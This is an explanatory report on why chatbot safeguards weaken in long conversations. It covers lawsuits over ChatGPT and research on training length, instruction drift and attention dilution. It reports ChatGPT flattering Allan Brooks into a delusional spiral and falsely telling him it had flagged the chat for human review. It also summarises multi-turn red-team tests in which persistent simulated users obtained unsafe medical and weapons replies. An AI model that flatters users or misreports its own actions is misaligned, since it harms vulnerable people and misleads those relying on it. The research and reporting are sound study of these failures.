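The claims became much wilder over the month, but ChatGPT had been flattering Brooks since his early remark about a 4D world. His lawyers point out that in April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made it "noticeably more sycophantic", and they argue that the withdrawal did not fix the problem. A chatbot that agrees too readily from the start could produce a spiral without becoming any more agreeable, because a long conversation gives the ideas it agrees with time to become more extreme.

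According to Adler, OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This is encouraging because it means software can recognise problems in a chatbot's messages without diagnosing the user. But the flags are useful only if the company checks for them during the conversation and acts on them. Brooks's spiral continued for weeks, and he escaped it by consulting a competitor's product.

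### ChatGPT's promise to report itself

When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it first defended the theory. After a long exchange, it wrote that it had reinforced a convincing story and that this "became a feedback loop". The explanation is plausible, but it is poor evidence about what went wrong inside the model, because by then Brooks believed that ChatGPT had misled him, and it was again telling him what he already thought.

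It also listed what he had been through, including skipped meals and calls to security agencies. His lawyers argue that this shows OpenAI knew about his condition. The list shows only that the information was in the model's context or memory notes, not that any employee had seen it.

Brooks then asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It said it would escalate the matter for internal review "right now". When he doubted this, it told him that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had raised another manually. A few hours later it said the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot flag a conversation, request a human review, or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

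Chatbots can make this kind of mistake in short conversations too. Bing Chat threatened to report Marvin von Hagen to the authorities in its reply to a single message. The mistake is more dangerous after a month, when the user relies on the chatbot and may believe that help is coming. Another distressed user Adler describes, who died in April 2025, believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

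Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing a severe psychological impact and offering the transcripts. After some automated messages, the team told him how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He objected that he was reporting psychological harm, and received a general explanation of why chatbots make things up. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, with no better result. Even if the model's failure was hard to foresee, Brooks had reported it in detail, and OpenAI seems not to have recognised what he was reporting.

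### What OpenAI admitted

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on 26 August, the day the Raines sued. The statement refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming anyone, and most of it describes safeguards. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to direct suicidal users to services such as 988, the US crisis line, or Samaritans in the UK. Separate classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, block replies that break the rules. Human reviewers look at threats to other people, but for privacy reasons OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

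In a section on where these systems fall short, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and can sometimes be less reliable in long ones, because as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its one example, ChatGPT correctly gives a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but much later in the conversation it might write a reply that breaks the safeguards.

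OpenAI's admission is stronger evidence than a critic's complaint would be, because the company can see far more conversations than any outsider and had little reason to invent a weakness on the day it faced a wrongful-death suit. It also wrote that it had "learned over time" about the problem, so it had known for a while, though it did not say how long. But the description also suited the company in one way, since a safeguard that usually works and sometimes weakens is easier to defend than a product that did harm because OpenAI designed it badly, which is what the Raines allege.

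OpenAI's wording is vague on two important points. The model does not change during a chat, so OpenAI presumably means that its training has less effect on the replies. "Many messages over a long period of time" could describe one very long chat or hundreds of short ones, but OpenAI treated trouble across several chats as a separate problem. It wrote that it was researching how to make ChatGPT respond properly if someone mentioned suicide in one chat and then opened another.

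The hotline example is also ambiguous. The user mentions suicidal intent at the start, but OpenAI does not say what the user writes before the bad answer at the end. If the user repeats the same statement, the model has become less reliable, but if the user asks a more specific or better-disguised question, the model might have failed on it at turn 1 as well.

OpenAI published no failure rates, so it is hard to know what "less reliable" means. Suppose that any reply to a distressed user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the safeguards, however long the conversation has lasted. A 10-turn conversation then has about a 1% chance of containing a bad reply, and a 1,000-turn conversation has about a 63% chance. Long conversations would be far more dangerous even though the safeguards had not degraded. OpenAI's wording, however, implies that each reply becomes more likely to be bad as the conversation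 goes on. To show this, OpenAI would need to publish the failure rate per reply at different conversation lengths.

OpenAI also did not say in the statement how long a conversation runs before the trouble starts, or why it happens. Microsoft had explained both for Bing Chat in February 2023. OpenAI did report that GPT-5, which had become ChatGPT's default model that month, produced over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, but it did not say whether the improvement held in long conversations. It announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026).

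Other parts of the August statement describe failures that don't depend on a conversation's length. OpenAI wrote that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is, which the Raines' lawyers say happened with Adam's last photograph. It also described a hypothetical user who has not slept for two nights and thinks he can drive around the clock because he is invincible. OpenAI said ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. This resembles Brooks's case much more closely than the hotline example, and it could happen in the first reply.

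### The lawsuits by December 2026

Courts have moved slowly. The Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026), signed by Judge Stephen Murphy on 3 February, coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines' and Brooks's, in a single proceeding. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side of the litigation, which by then also named Microsoft as a defendant (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

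By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability. This question could decide the cases without anyone establishing why the chatbot behaved as it did.

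In April, a federal judge refused to halt another wrongful death suit against OpenAI, about a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that these complaints share long identical passages and that many of their claims resemble ones the states had recently settled with Meta. Two days after the states sued, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private suits.

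One of the three cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that his conversations changed sharply after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor and philosopher Marcus Aurelius. They say ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and later romanticised death when he wrote about suicide. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, his father says that the words "eudaimonia" (Greek for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Mathias died eight months after OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default and promised to strengthen its safeguards in long conversations. If his family's account is right, the problem outlasted GPT-4o, the model that Adam and Brooks used. It would therefore not be peculiar to that model, even though the lawyers in the first group of cases told the court that all their clients had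 used the same version of ChatGPT.

There is much less public evidence about other companies. In October 2024, two of the law firms now suing OpenAI brought what they call the first wrongful-death case against an AI company. They sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play invented characters, and have since taken on five more families with claims against the same defendants. In their memorandum to the Superior Court of California, the firms mention these cases only briefly and do not describe how any of the conversations changed over time.

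## First explanation: training and tests covered mostly short conversations

One explanation for the failures of Bing Chat and ChatGPT is that their training included few long conversations. In post-training, developers reward a model for good single replies in short conversations, then test it on conversations of about the same length. Neither the training nor the tests cover turn 100, so if the model behaves badly there, its developers learn about it from users. Researchers call the general problem distribution shift, meaning a difference between the conditions under which developers build a system and those under which people use it.

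In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) blame "a mismatch between current safety-training pipelines and real-world use". In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about ordinary chat ability. OpenAI has said that its safeguards work better in short exchanges, and Microsoft has said that internal testing would not typically find long sessions. Both statements fit this explanation, but neither company said that its training conversations were too short.

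### How long the training conversations are

Meta, which makes the Llama models, has published some of the most detailed figures on the length of training conversations. For *Llama 2* (2023), it paid people to write prompts and choose the better of two replies. It collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons, from conversations that averaged 3.9 turns. The *Llama 2* paper also lists seven public collections of the same kind. Conversations in the two from Anthropic average 3.0 turns, and those in the other five have one turn each.

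A year later the numbers had barely changed. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the comparisons came from conversations averaging 3.8 turns, and the example conversations used for fine-tuning averaged 4.7 turns and 846 tokens. Meta did not publish how widely the lengths varied, so some conversations may have been much longer. The fine-tuning figures cover only the data meant to make the model helpful, and the safety data may differ.

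Long texts made up only 0.11% of Llama 3's fine-tuning examples but, at about 38,000 tokens each, roughly 5% of the text. They averaged only 6.7 turns, so they were not long conversations. Meta had an earlier model generate them from long documents and code because people find it too tedious to read and judge so much text. This training helps a model find a fact in a long report, but it probably helps less when a user keeps returning to a chatbot with the same worry.

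Meta also scored replies one at a time during training. Its annotators held conversations of several turns and compared two replies at each turn, and Meta then split every conversation into separate examples. A reply scored well if it suited what came before, even if the conversation as a whole was going badly. Someone comparing two replies to Allan Brooks might reasonably have preferred the warmer one every time, and together those replies could still have led to a delusional spiral.

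These figures are now two or three years old, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not published comparable ones for their current chatbots. Open research, at least, had changed little by March 2026. Graf and colleagues found that published training recipes, including the one for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, still consisted mainly of single-turn examples. Developers who included longer conversations had not systematically studied what those conversations added.

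### How long the tests are

Multi-turn safety tests commonly have three to ten turns, according to Salmani and Lewis. *SafeMT* (2025), which tests how models respond to harmful requests that come with images, uses two to eight. Tests of ordinary ability have been about as short. The conversations in the datasets that *MT-OSC* (2026) uses have at most 12 turns, and the vast majority have ten or fewer.

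Some newer tests are much longer. In October 2025, OpenAI reported results from a 40-turn test about suicide and self-harm. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested instruction-following over 50 turns, and *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) introduced tasks in Chinese with 12 to 76 turns. Both measure memory and instruction-following rather than safeguards. *CompanionSafe*, a safety test for companion chatbots published in October 2026, stops at seven turns, although the Replika users who donated their chats to researchers had a median of 30 turns.

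Tests are short partly because long conversations take more computation. In the earlier example of a chat with 400 tokens a turn, the model processes about 72 times as much text over a hundred turns as over ten, unless the software reuses earlier computation. Privacy is another reason. *DelusionEval* (2026) replays real conversations from people who reported psychological harm, but uses only limited stretches of them, partly because nobody could reliably remove identifying details from longer ones.

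Graf and colleagues stopped at eight user messages for a different reason. They wanted to measure conversational skill separately from how well a model handles long texts. That makes sense for their purpose, but their test therefore cannot detect a fault that only long texts cause.

### The clinical case for judging whole conversations

A longer test can still miss a problem if it scores only the last reply. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that mental health risks often build up gradually. A user may sleep less, stop seeing other people and think about little except the chatbot, without the chatbot writing anything openly unsafe. They say newer tests usually use five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

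Morrin and colleagues compare chatbot testing with medical training, where examiners judge a trainee doctor's safety on a whole interview, usually dozens of turns long, with an actor playing the patient, rather than on one scripted line. They want chatbot testers to report whether the model confirms a delusion or helps with something harmful at each turn, when it first suggests getting help, and whether it keeps suggesting it. One existing test, Psychosis-bench, tracks these things over 12 turns.

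They also want researchers to study the user. After a conversation, researchers could ask participants how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief and how strongly they want to keep chatting. Later, they could ask how the participants slept. A transcript can't show this, because two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind.

Brooks's case shows why the whole conversation matters. ChatGPT's first compliment to him was mild flattery and would probably have passed a test that looked at that reply alone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* similarly says that a message that looks harmless by itself can be part of a worrying pattern.

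However, Morrin and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, and they do not show which turn-by-turn scores predict harm to real people. They propose to find out by asking patients to donate transcripts and, ideally, linking the transcripts to health records. They also suggest a minimum of five turns per test, the same length they criticise, though they would prefer longer tests and want researchers to check short tests against long ones.

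### Does training on short conversations cause failures in long ones?

A model trained mostly on short conversations may still behave well in long ones. Language models often handle situations their training did not cover, and a model that politely refuses a request at turn 4 might do the same at turn 400.

Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggests that training on short text can weaken a model's handling of long text, but doesn't always. When Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 on short examples only, the model became significantly worse at tasks involving long texts, which it had learned to handle in pre-training. Making 0.1% of the examples long gave the best balance between performance on short and long texts. In the next stage, when Meta trained the model on people's preferences, using only short examples didn't cause this harm. Meta suspected that the stage was too brief to do much damage. These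 tests measured the model's ability rather than its safeguards.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, put the argument in mathematical form. Developers often train a model on recorded conversations, in which a person or another model wrote the earlier replies. In use, the model reads its own earlier replies instead. For example, a maths tutor chatbot trained only on flawless lessons has never had to recover from a mistake. If it makes a small one and the pupil gets confused, it may make things worse.

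Let *d* be the average difference, at each turn, between the model's reply probabilities and those of whoever wrote the recorded replies. A difference at turn 1 can affect all *H* turns of a conversation, one at turn 2 can affect the remaining *H* − 1, and so on. If a single reply can score at most *R*, Wang and colleagues' theorem implies that the total scores of the two differ by no more than

*R* × *d* × *H*(*H* + 1)/2.

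This comes to 15 × *R* × *d* for 5 turns and 1,275 × *R* × *d* for 50 turns, so a conversation ten times as long can go wrong by 85 times as much.

Wang and colleagues write that this shift "severely degrades dialogue quality", but the theorem gives only an upper limit, and a real model may stay far below it. The limit also becomes uninformative in long conversations. If each reply scores between −*R* and *R*, two models' total scores over 50 turns can differ by at most 100*R*. But with *d* = 0.1, a small value on a scale from 0 to 2, the formula gives a limit of 127.5*R*.

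Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence in *Regressing the Relative Future*. They trained several versions of a small Llama model on conversations of up to five turns. A larger Llama then simulated the user, and GPT-4 compared each version's replies with those of the original model. One version was trained only on the last reply of recorded conversations. GPT-4 preferred it 56.2% of the time at turn 1 but only 48.8% at turn 5, so the benefit had disappeared by then. When the same method used conversations that the model had generated itself, the figures were 56.8% and 52.4%.

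With 500 test conversations, the gap between 48.8% and 52.4% could be chance. Gao and colleagues' method reached 59.4% on turn 5, but it also scored whole conversations instead of last replies, so the model's practice with its own earlier replies may not explain all of the improvement. Either way, the first version lost its advantage within five turns, a length its training had covered.

### Salmani and Lewis's experiment

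Salmani and Lewis measured safeguards over much longer conversations. They tested three open models with two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a program called Llama Guard labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

They report results by "depth", which counts single messages after the opening request. The chatbot's first reply is at depth 1, its sixth at depth 11 and its fifty-first at depth 101. To reach depth 11, they had the model write two versions of every message, which produced a tree of 2,048 possible conversations. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. Such a tree would be impossibly large at depth 101, so they sampled 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request.

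| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

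The share of safe replies fell in all six cases, from 85–100% at the start to 38–61% at the sixth reply and 15–44% at the fifty-first. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed this decline. Two university researchers found the problem using an automated user, which counts against the claim by Microsoft's Kevin Scott that nobody could find such problems in a laboratory.

Conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so by the fifty-first reply, many models' transcripts already contained an unsafe one. The results therefore don't show how often a model that has refused fifty times gives in on the next try. Salmani and Lewis used only two requests, and no human checked Llama Guard's labels. Those labels may have become less reliable as the conversations grew more hostile. The simulated user was also trying to get something harmful, whereas Brooks wanted to know whether his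 theory was true.

Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length alone caused the decline. The user's messages and the model's concessions accumulate as a conversation continues, and their experiment cannot separate the effects of this accumulation from the effect of the number of turns.

### Why unfamiliar length can't be the whole cause

The timing of the decline is a serious problem for this explanation. The decline began around depth 3 or 4, by the second or third reply, and on average about 70% of the total fall had happened by the sixth reply. Ordinary tests cover conversations of these lengths, and Meta's training conversations averaged about four turns. If models failed because long conversations were unfamiliar, their safeguards should have held for the first several turns and weakened after that. *SafeMT* likewise found that many models gave more unsafe replies in two-turn conversations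 than to single requests.

The 50-turn conversations tested by Canaverde and colleagues raise a further difficulty for this explanation. Even though the simulated users made only harmless requests, models followed a formatting or style instruction less and less often as the conversation went on. But when the user replaced that instruction with a new one, even at turn 41, the models followed it about as well as they had followed the original at turn 1. If they couldn't handle a conversation that long, they should have failed on the new instruction too. Length may still have reduced performance somewhat, because accuracy fell faster after the new instruction than it had after the original.

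Defenders of this explanation can reply that the models were unprepared for the *kind* of conversation. A typical four-turn training conversation might contain a question, two follow-ups and a thank-you, but is less likely to contain a user who won't accept a refusal, or an earlier reply in which the model has already given in. A conversation with either of these could be unfamiliar by its second turn, and would usually differ more from the training data as it got longer. Gao and colleagues' experiment supports this reply, since their model lost its advantage at a familiar length when the conversation contained its own earlier replies.

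The reply is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because after any failure someone can say that the conversation must have been unfamiliar in some way. To avoid this, researchers would need to measure how much a conversation resembles the training data before they see how the model behaves. Hostility was also not entirely new to these systems. Meta told the people who wrote its Llama 2 safety data to concentrate on adversarial prompts, so at least some training covered users trying to get harmful answers.

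### What training on longer conversations should do

Training on long but ordinary conversations should make safeguards last longer if length is the problem, but should help little if the kind of conversation matters more. In that second case, training on short conversations that include stubborn users or the model's own earlier mistakes should help even at turn 50.

Training with more turns seems to help. Graf and colleagues added 10,000 artificial conversations of two to eight user messages to Olmo 3's fine-tuning. They had another model compare Olmo 3's replies late in a conversation with its replies to the same requests asked alone. The late replies won 30.1% of the time before the extra training and 42.9% afterwards. A rate of 50% would mean that the earlier turns did no harm. Quality also declined more slowly from turn to turn. But Olmo 3 got worse at following instructions and answering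 knowledge questions in single-turn tests. Graf and colleagues did not test safeguards.

*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports that safety training on multi-turn conversations reduced unsafe replies at every conversation length in *SafeMT*. In *LongSafety* (2024), a small amount of safety training on long texts made two models safer with both long and short texts. OpenAI expected 95% reliability in longer conversations after an update in October 2025, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*.

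These results are encouraging for developers, but they don't show that training mostly on short conversations caused the original failures. Glasses correct poor eyesight even though a lack of glasses didn't cause it. The gains on short texts in *LongSafety* suggest that extra safety training may help at all lengths, rather than filling a gap specific to long ones.

The practice conversations also have to be realistic. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model with a simulated user instead of recorded conversations, its accuracy in maths tutoring rose from 85.0% to 89.3%, but its document-editing score fell from 33.8 to 26.1. They attribute the fall to simulated users that agree too readily, which lets a model earn rewards without doing the task. After they trained the simulated user on example conversations so that it would object more like a person, the scores rose to 91.5% and 34.6.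 However, the examples came from another language model, so real people might still behave differently.

A fairer test of the explanation would use two copies of one model. Researchers would give one copy extra safety training in long, ordinary conversations, and the other the same amount in short, difficult ones. They would then compare how often each copy gave an unsafe reply at turn 50, using kinds of conversation that neither copy was trained on.

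## Second explanation: instructions lose their hold as text accumulates

In the earlier example of a chat with 400 tokens a turn, the operator's instructions make up 91% of what the chatbot reads at turn 1 and 2.5% at turn 100. Some researchers think this is why chatbots forget instructions. As other text piles up, the instructions influence each reply less, and the chatbot returns to its default behaviour or picks up habits from the conversation. This is usually called instruction drift. The proposed cause is attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each piece of earlier text affects the next token.

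### How attention divides its weight

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each with many attention heads. A head lets a token draw information from the tokens before it. It compares the newest token with each earlier one and computes a score for how relevant the earlier token is. Then it turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes information from all the tokens in proportion to those weights. If the scores are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the weight of token *i* is

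e^*sᵢ* / (e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂ + … ).

Because the formula is exponential, a token whose score is 2.3 points higher than another's gets ten times the weight.

The total is fixed, so new text can gain weight only if older text loses it. Suppose a system prompt has 200 tokens, and a head gives each of them ten times the weight of a token from the chat. Together they count for as much as 2,000 chat tokens. After *n* tokens of chat, the system prompt's share of the weight is

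2,000 / (2,000 + *n*).

The instructions' weight falls to 50% after 2,000 tokens of chat, or five turns, and to about 5% after 40,000 tokens, or 100 turns. Because the drop comes so early, it can account for failures that begin within a few turns, which the first explanation struggles to explain.

Real models often have thousands of heads, and the scores depend on the text, so a head may put little weight on the system prompt for most of a reply and more when it becomes relevant. Keeping the share at 50% after 40,000 tokens would take a weight of 200 per instruction token instead of 10. The score would only have to rise from 2.3 to 5.3, and training could in principle produce that increase. A small share may also be enough. If 5% of a head's weight falls on "answer only in French", that could still determine the language of the reply.

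An instruction can also act indirectly, through the replies the chatbot has already written. After thirty replies in French, the chatbot has thirty examples of French in its context, and these can keep it writing in French even if the original instruction now gets little weight.

So training can offset the tendency toward dilution, but it takes experiments to find out how far developers have done so. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* that models with very large context windows can take in far more text than they can reliably use.

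### Two chatbots talking to each other

The attention explanation of drift comes mainly from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers set up conversations between two copies of the same model, one playing the user and the other the chatbot, each with its own system prompt. For example, the chatbot's prompt might be "Always reply in French", while the user's might tell it to be very happy and joyful. The researchers wrote 100 of these prompts, each with a test question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1.

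After an eight-turn conversation, the researchers went back to each turn, replaced the user's message with the test question, and scored the chatbot's new answer. This showed how well the chatbot was following its instructions at each turn, without the question affecting the rest of the conversation.

Across 200 eight-turn conversations, Meta's Llama 2 70B followed its instructions less and less as each conversation went on. It also began to follow the simulated user's instructions, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from the user's messages. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still fell by 10%.

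Li and colleagues then measured the share of attention that went to the system prompt in a smaller model, Llama 2 7B. In the attention head they plotted, the share dropped sharply between turns but stayed almost level while the chatbot wrote a reply. The formula above would give a smooth decline, because it treats tokens from the chatbot and the user alike. The drops suggest that text from someone else reduces attention to the system prompt more than text the model has written itself.

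Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why instructions lose their hold. A model represents each token as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the arrows for the system prompt lie in a narrow cone, and the model writes new text by mixing them, its own text stays close to that cone. A user's message can add arrows that point in new directions and widen the cone, so the instructions take up less of it. They prove this only for a simplified model that leaves out part of each layer.

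In the plotted head, attention to the system prompt fell during conversations, but the paper acknowledges that this shows only a co-occurrence with drift. It also measures attention and drift in models of different sizes. Better evidence comes from its proposed remedy, split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention. If the share is *π*, the method replaces it with *π*^*k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 5% becomes about 22%.

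Split-softmax reduced drift, but stronger versions also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. For the same loss on the exam, split-softmax did at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, though repetition worked better in the later turns. This shows that attention affects obedience, but not that lost attention caused the drift, because extra attention to an instruction would probably help even if the drift had another cause.

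Training affects attention too. Li and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which Meta had trained with human feedback, paid more attention to the system prompt than the version without that training did. They ultimately attribute drift to models being trained on single replies but used in open-ended conversation, so their explanation overlaps with the first one.

### What the chatbot has already done

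Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) separated the instruction from the chatbot's own behaviour in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*. They gave four open models recorded conversations of 10, 25 or 50 turns that began with an instruction such as "Respond using bullet points". In one version they edited all the chatbot's earlier replies to follow the instruction, in another they edited them all to break it, and in a third they left them alone. Then they asked a final question and checked whether the model's answer followed the instruction. They also tried repeating the instruction in every user message. The results for Llama 3 70B were:

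| Earlier replies | Where the instruction appears | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All follow it | First message only | 83% | 82% | 78% |
| All follow it | Every message | 92% | 92% | 85% |
| Unedited | First message only | 63% | 53% | 49% |
| Unedited | Every message | 75% | 64% | 61% |
| All break it | First message only | 59% | 31% | 16% |
| All break it | Every message | 76% | 53% | 31% |

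When the instruction appeared only in the first message, the three kinds of 50-turn conversation were almost equally long, at 4,700 to 4,900 tokens. Yet compliance ranged from 16% to 78%, depending on what the chatbot had done earlier. If dilution were the main cause, compliance should have been similar in all three.

Repeating the instruction in every message keeps its share of the text roughly constant and puts a copy right before the answer. This raised compliance at every length, but compliance still fell as the conversations grew, so something other than a shrinking share must have caused the fall.

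The most likely cause is that language models continue patterns. Robinette and colleagues also removed the instruction altogether but kept the replies that obeyed it. Llama 3 70B still followed the missing instruction 51% of the time after 10 turns and 59% after 50, because it had more examples to copy. It complied about 35% of the time with unedited replies and no instruction, because some of the instructions, such as never using the word "hate", are easy to follow by accident.

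Dilution and copying can work together. A weakened instruction might lead to one bad reply, which the model then copies. Robinette and colleagues tested this by putting one rule-breaking reply near the end of an otherwise obedient conversation and letting the model write the next four. In 50-turn conversations, Google's Gemma 2 27B then followed the instruction 32% of the time, compared with 64% without the inserted reply. When the researchers repeated the instruction after each failure, the model followed it 76% of the time.

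They also tried forcing the model to attend to the instruction by fixing the instruction's contribution at 60%, however long the conversation was. Gemma 2 27B then complied 81% of the time at 50 turns. But the same method lowered the smaller Gemma 7B's compliance from 58% to 39%, and stronger settings made it produce gibberish.

These models are fairly old, and the instructions were in user messages rather than system prompts. Canaverde and colleagues found the same general decline in eleven models, including the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Over 50 turns, accuracy fell by an average of 26% when the model had one instruction, 38% when it had three from the start, and 63% when the user added instructions one at a time, up to three. Gemini did best but still lost up to 12% with one instruction and 40% when instructions accumulated.

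The models followed replacement instructions late in these conversations, which is hard to explain by either dilution or copying. A new instruction at turn 41 is a tiny part of the context, and the replies just before it followed a different rule. Perhaps models give extra weight to recent text, so that an instruction's distance from the end matters more than its share of the total. Dilution might still explain the faster decline afterwards, since the context contained more text by then.

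### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Users often reveal what they want bit by bit. Laban and Hayashi (2025) studied the effect of this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. In one of their problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the chatbot must work out how long he needs to have 60. When the problem is split across turns, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight, then reveals at most one more fact per turn. The conversation ends when the chatbot gets the right answer or the user has nothing left to reveal.

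"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on 600 tasks, including programming, database queries and summaries, and ran each task ten times per model. Scores were 39% lower on average when the task came in pieces over several messages. When the model got the same pieces as a list in one message, scores were only about 5% lower than with the original wording, so the rewording caused little of the loss.

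Laban and Hayashi divide the loss into ability and reliability. They measure ability by a model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) and unreliability by the gap between its best runs and its worst (the 10th percentile). Suppose a model's best and worst summaries of the same documents score 80 and 60 when it gets the whole task at once, but 75 and 25 when it gets the task in pieces. Its ability falls by only 5 points, but its unreliability rises from 20 to 50.

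When the task came in pieces, ability fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112% across the 15 models. The models could often still do the task, but were much more likely to go badly wrong. Making token choice as predictable as possible cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model had the whole task at once, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 when the task came in pieces.

The dilution of instructions by accumulating text can't explain most of the decline. GPT-4o and its smaller version had the same trouble in conversations of just two turns, when there was little text. In another test, the user ended the conversation by repeating every piece of the task in one message. This raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1 to 76.6. The model scored 90.9 when it got the same list with no conversation before it, so the remaining gap of 14 points must come from the earlier conversation.

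Laban and Hayashi found that models guess at missing facts, propose a full answer too early, and keep relying on that answer after the user has supplied the real facts. The models also paid too much attention to the first and last turns and neglected the middle ones. This suggests that age alone doesn't weaken a message, since the first turn is the oldest.

The strongest models in this experiment, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from the first half of 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. But the better models tested did not lose less of their score than the weaker ones. Most models, large or small, lost 30–40%, and the two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, did no better.

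### Does drift level off?

If instructions keep losing influence, a chatbot should get steadily worse. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) dispute that this happens in *Drift No More?*. They define drift as the difference between a model's next-token probabilities and GPT-4.1's, given the same conversation. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities are identical.

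Their model of drift is a recurrence, a rule that gives each turn's value from the one before:

*D*(next turn) = *D* + *g*(*D*) + noise − *δ*.

Here *D* is the current drift, *g*(*D*) is the systematic change, and *δ* is the effect of a reminder. In their calculations, they use a straight line, *g*(*D*) = *a* + *bD*. If *b* is negative, drift tends to fall when it is above −*a*/*b* and rise when it is below.

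For example, if *a* = 3, *b* = −0.3 and there is no noise, drift settles at 10. If it starts at 2, the next value is 2 + 3 − 0.6 = 4.4, followed by 6.1, 7.3 and 8.1. Each turn closes 30% of the remaining gap to 10. A reminder at every turn with *δ* = 1.2 would lower the final level to 6. But if a single reminder cuts drift from 10 to 6, the next values are 7.2 and 8.0, and drift keeps rising back towards 10.

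Dongre and colleagues tested this in two settings. In one, models repeatedly rewrote a passage in three formal bullet points while the user pushed for a chattier style. In the other, models played customers with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and the researchers measured how well the models stuck to it. Drift fluctuated but did not keep growing in either setting.

However, the conversations had only about eight to ten turns, and the fitted values are weak evidence of a force pulling drift back. For Llama 3.1 70B in the rewriting task, *a* was 15.5 and *b* was −1.05, so a drift of 5 jumps to about 15.3 in one turn and then stays near 14.8. When *b* is close to −1, the next value hardly depends on the current one, which would also be true if drift varied randomly around a fixed level. The results are evidence that drift did not grow over a few turns, but they can't rule out a slow rise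 over a hundred. The measure would also miss any drift that GPT-4.1 shared.

A more recent experiment found no levelling off. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models to play a student with ADHD talking to a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, or 14 turns. After every four messages, four language models rated how strongly the student showed ADHD symptoms, from 0 to 54.

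Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling at the end. About two-fifths of the drop came between the first two ratings. This fits the formula for dilution, which also gives the steepest loss at the start. But someone who has just described losing their homework may not bring it up again, so a student could show fewer symptoms in later messages while staying in character.

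Leins and colleagues don't think their result contradicts *Drift No More?*. The two experiments measured different things. A customer-service conversation also keeps returning to the customer's goal, while the friend in their experiment never repeated that the student had ADHD. If they are right, whether drift levels off depends partly on whether the conversation itself contains reminders.

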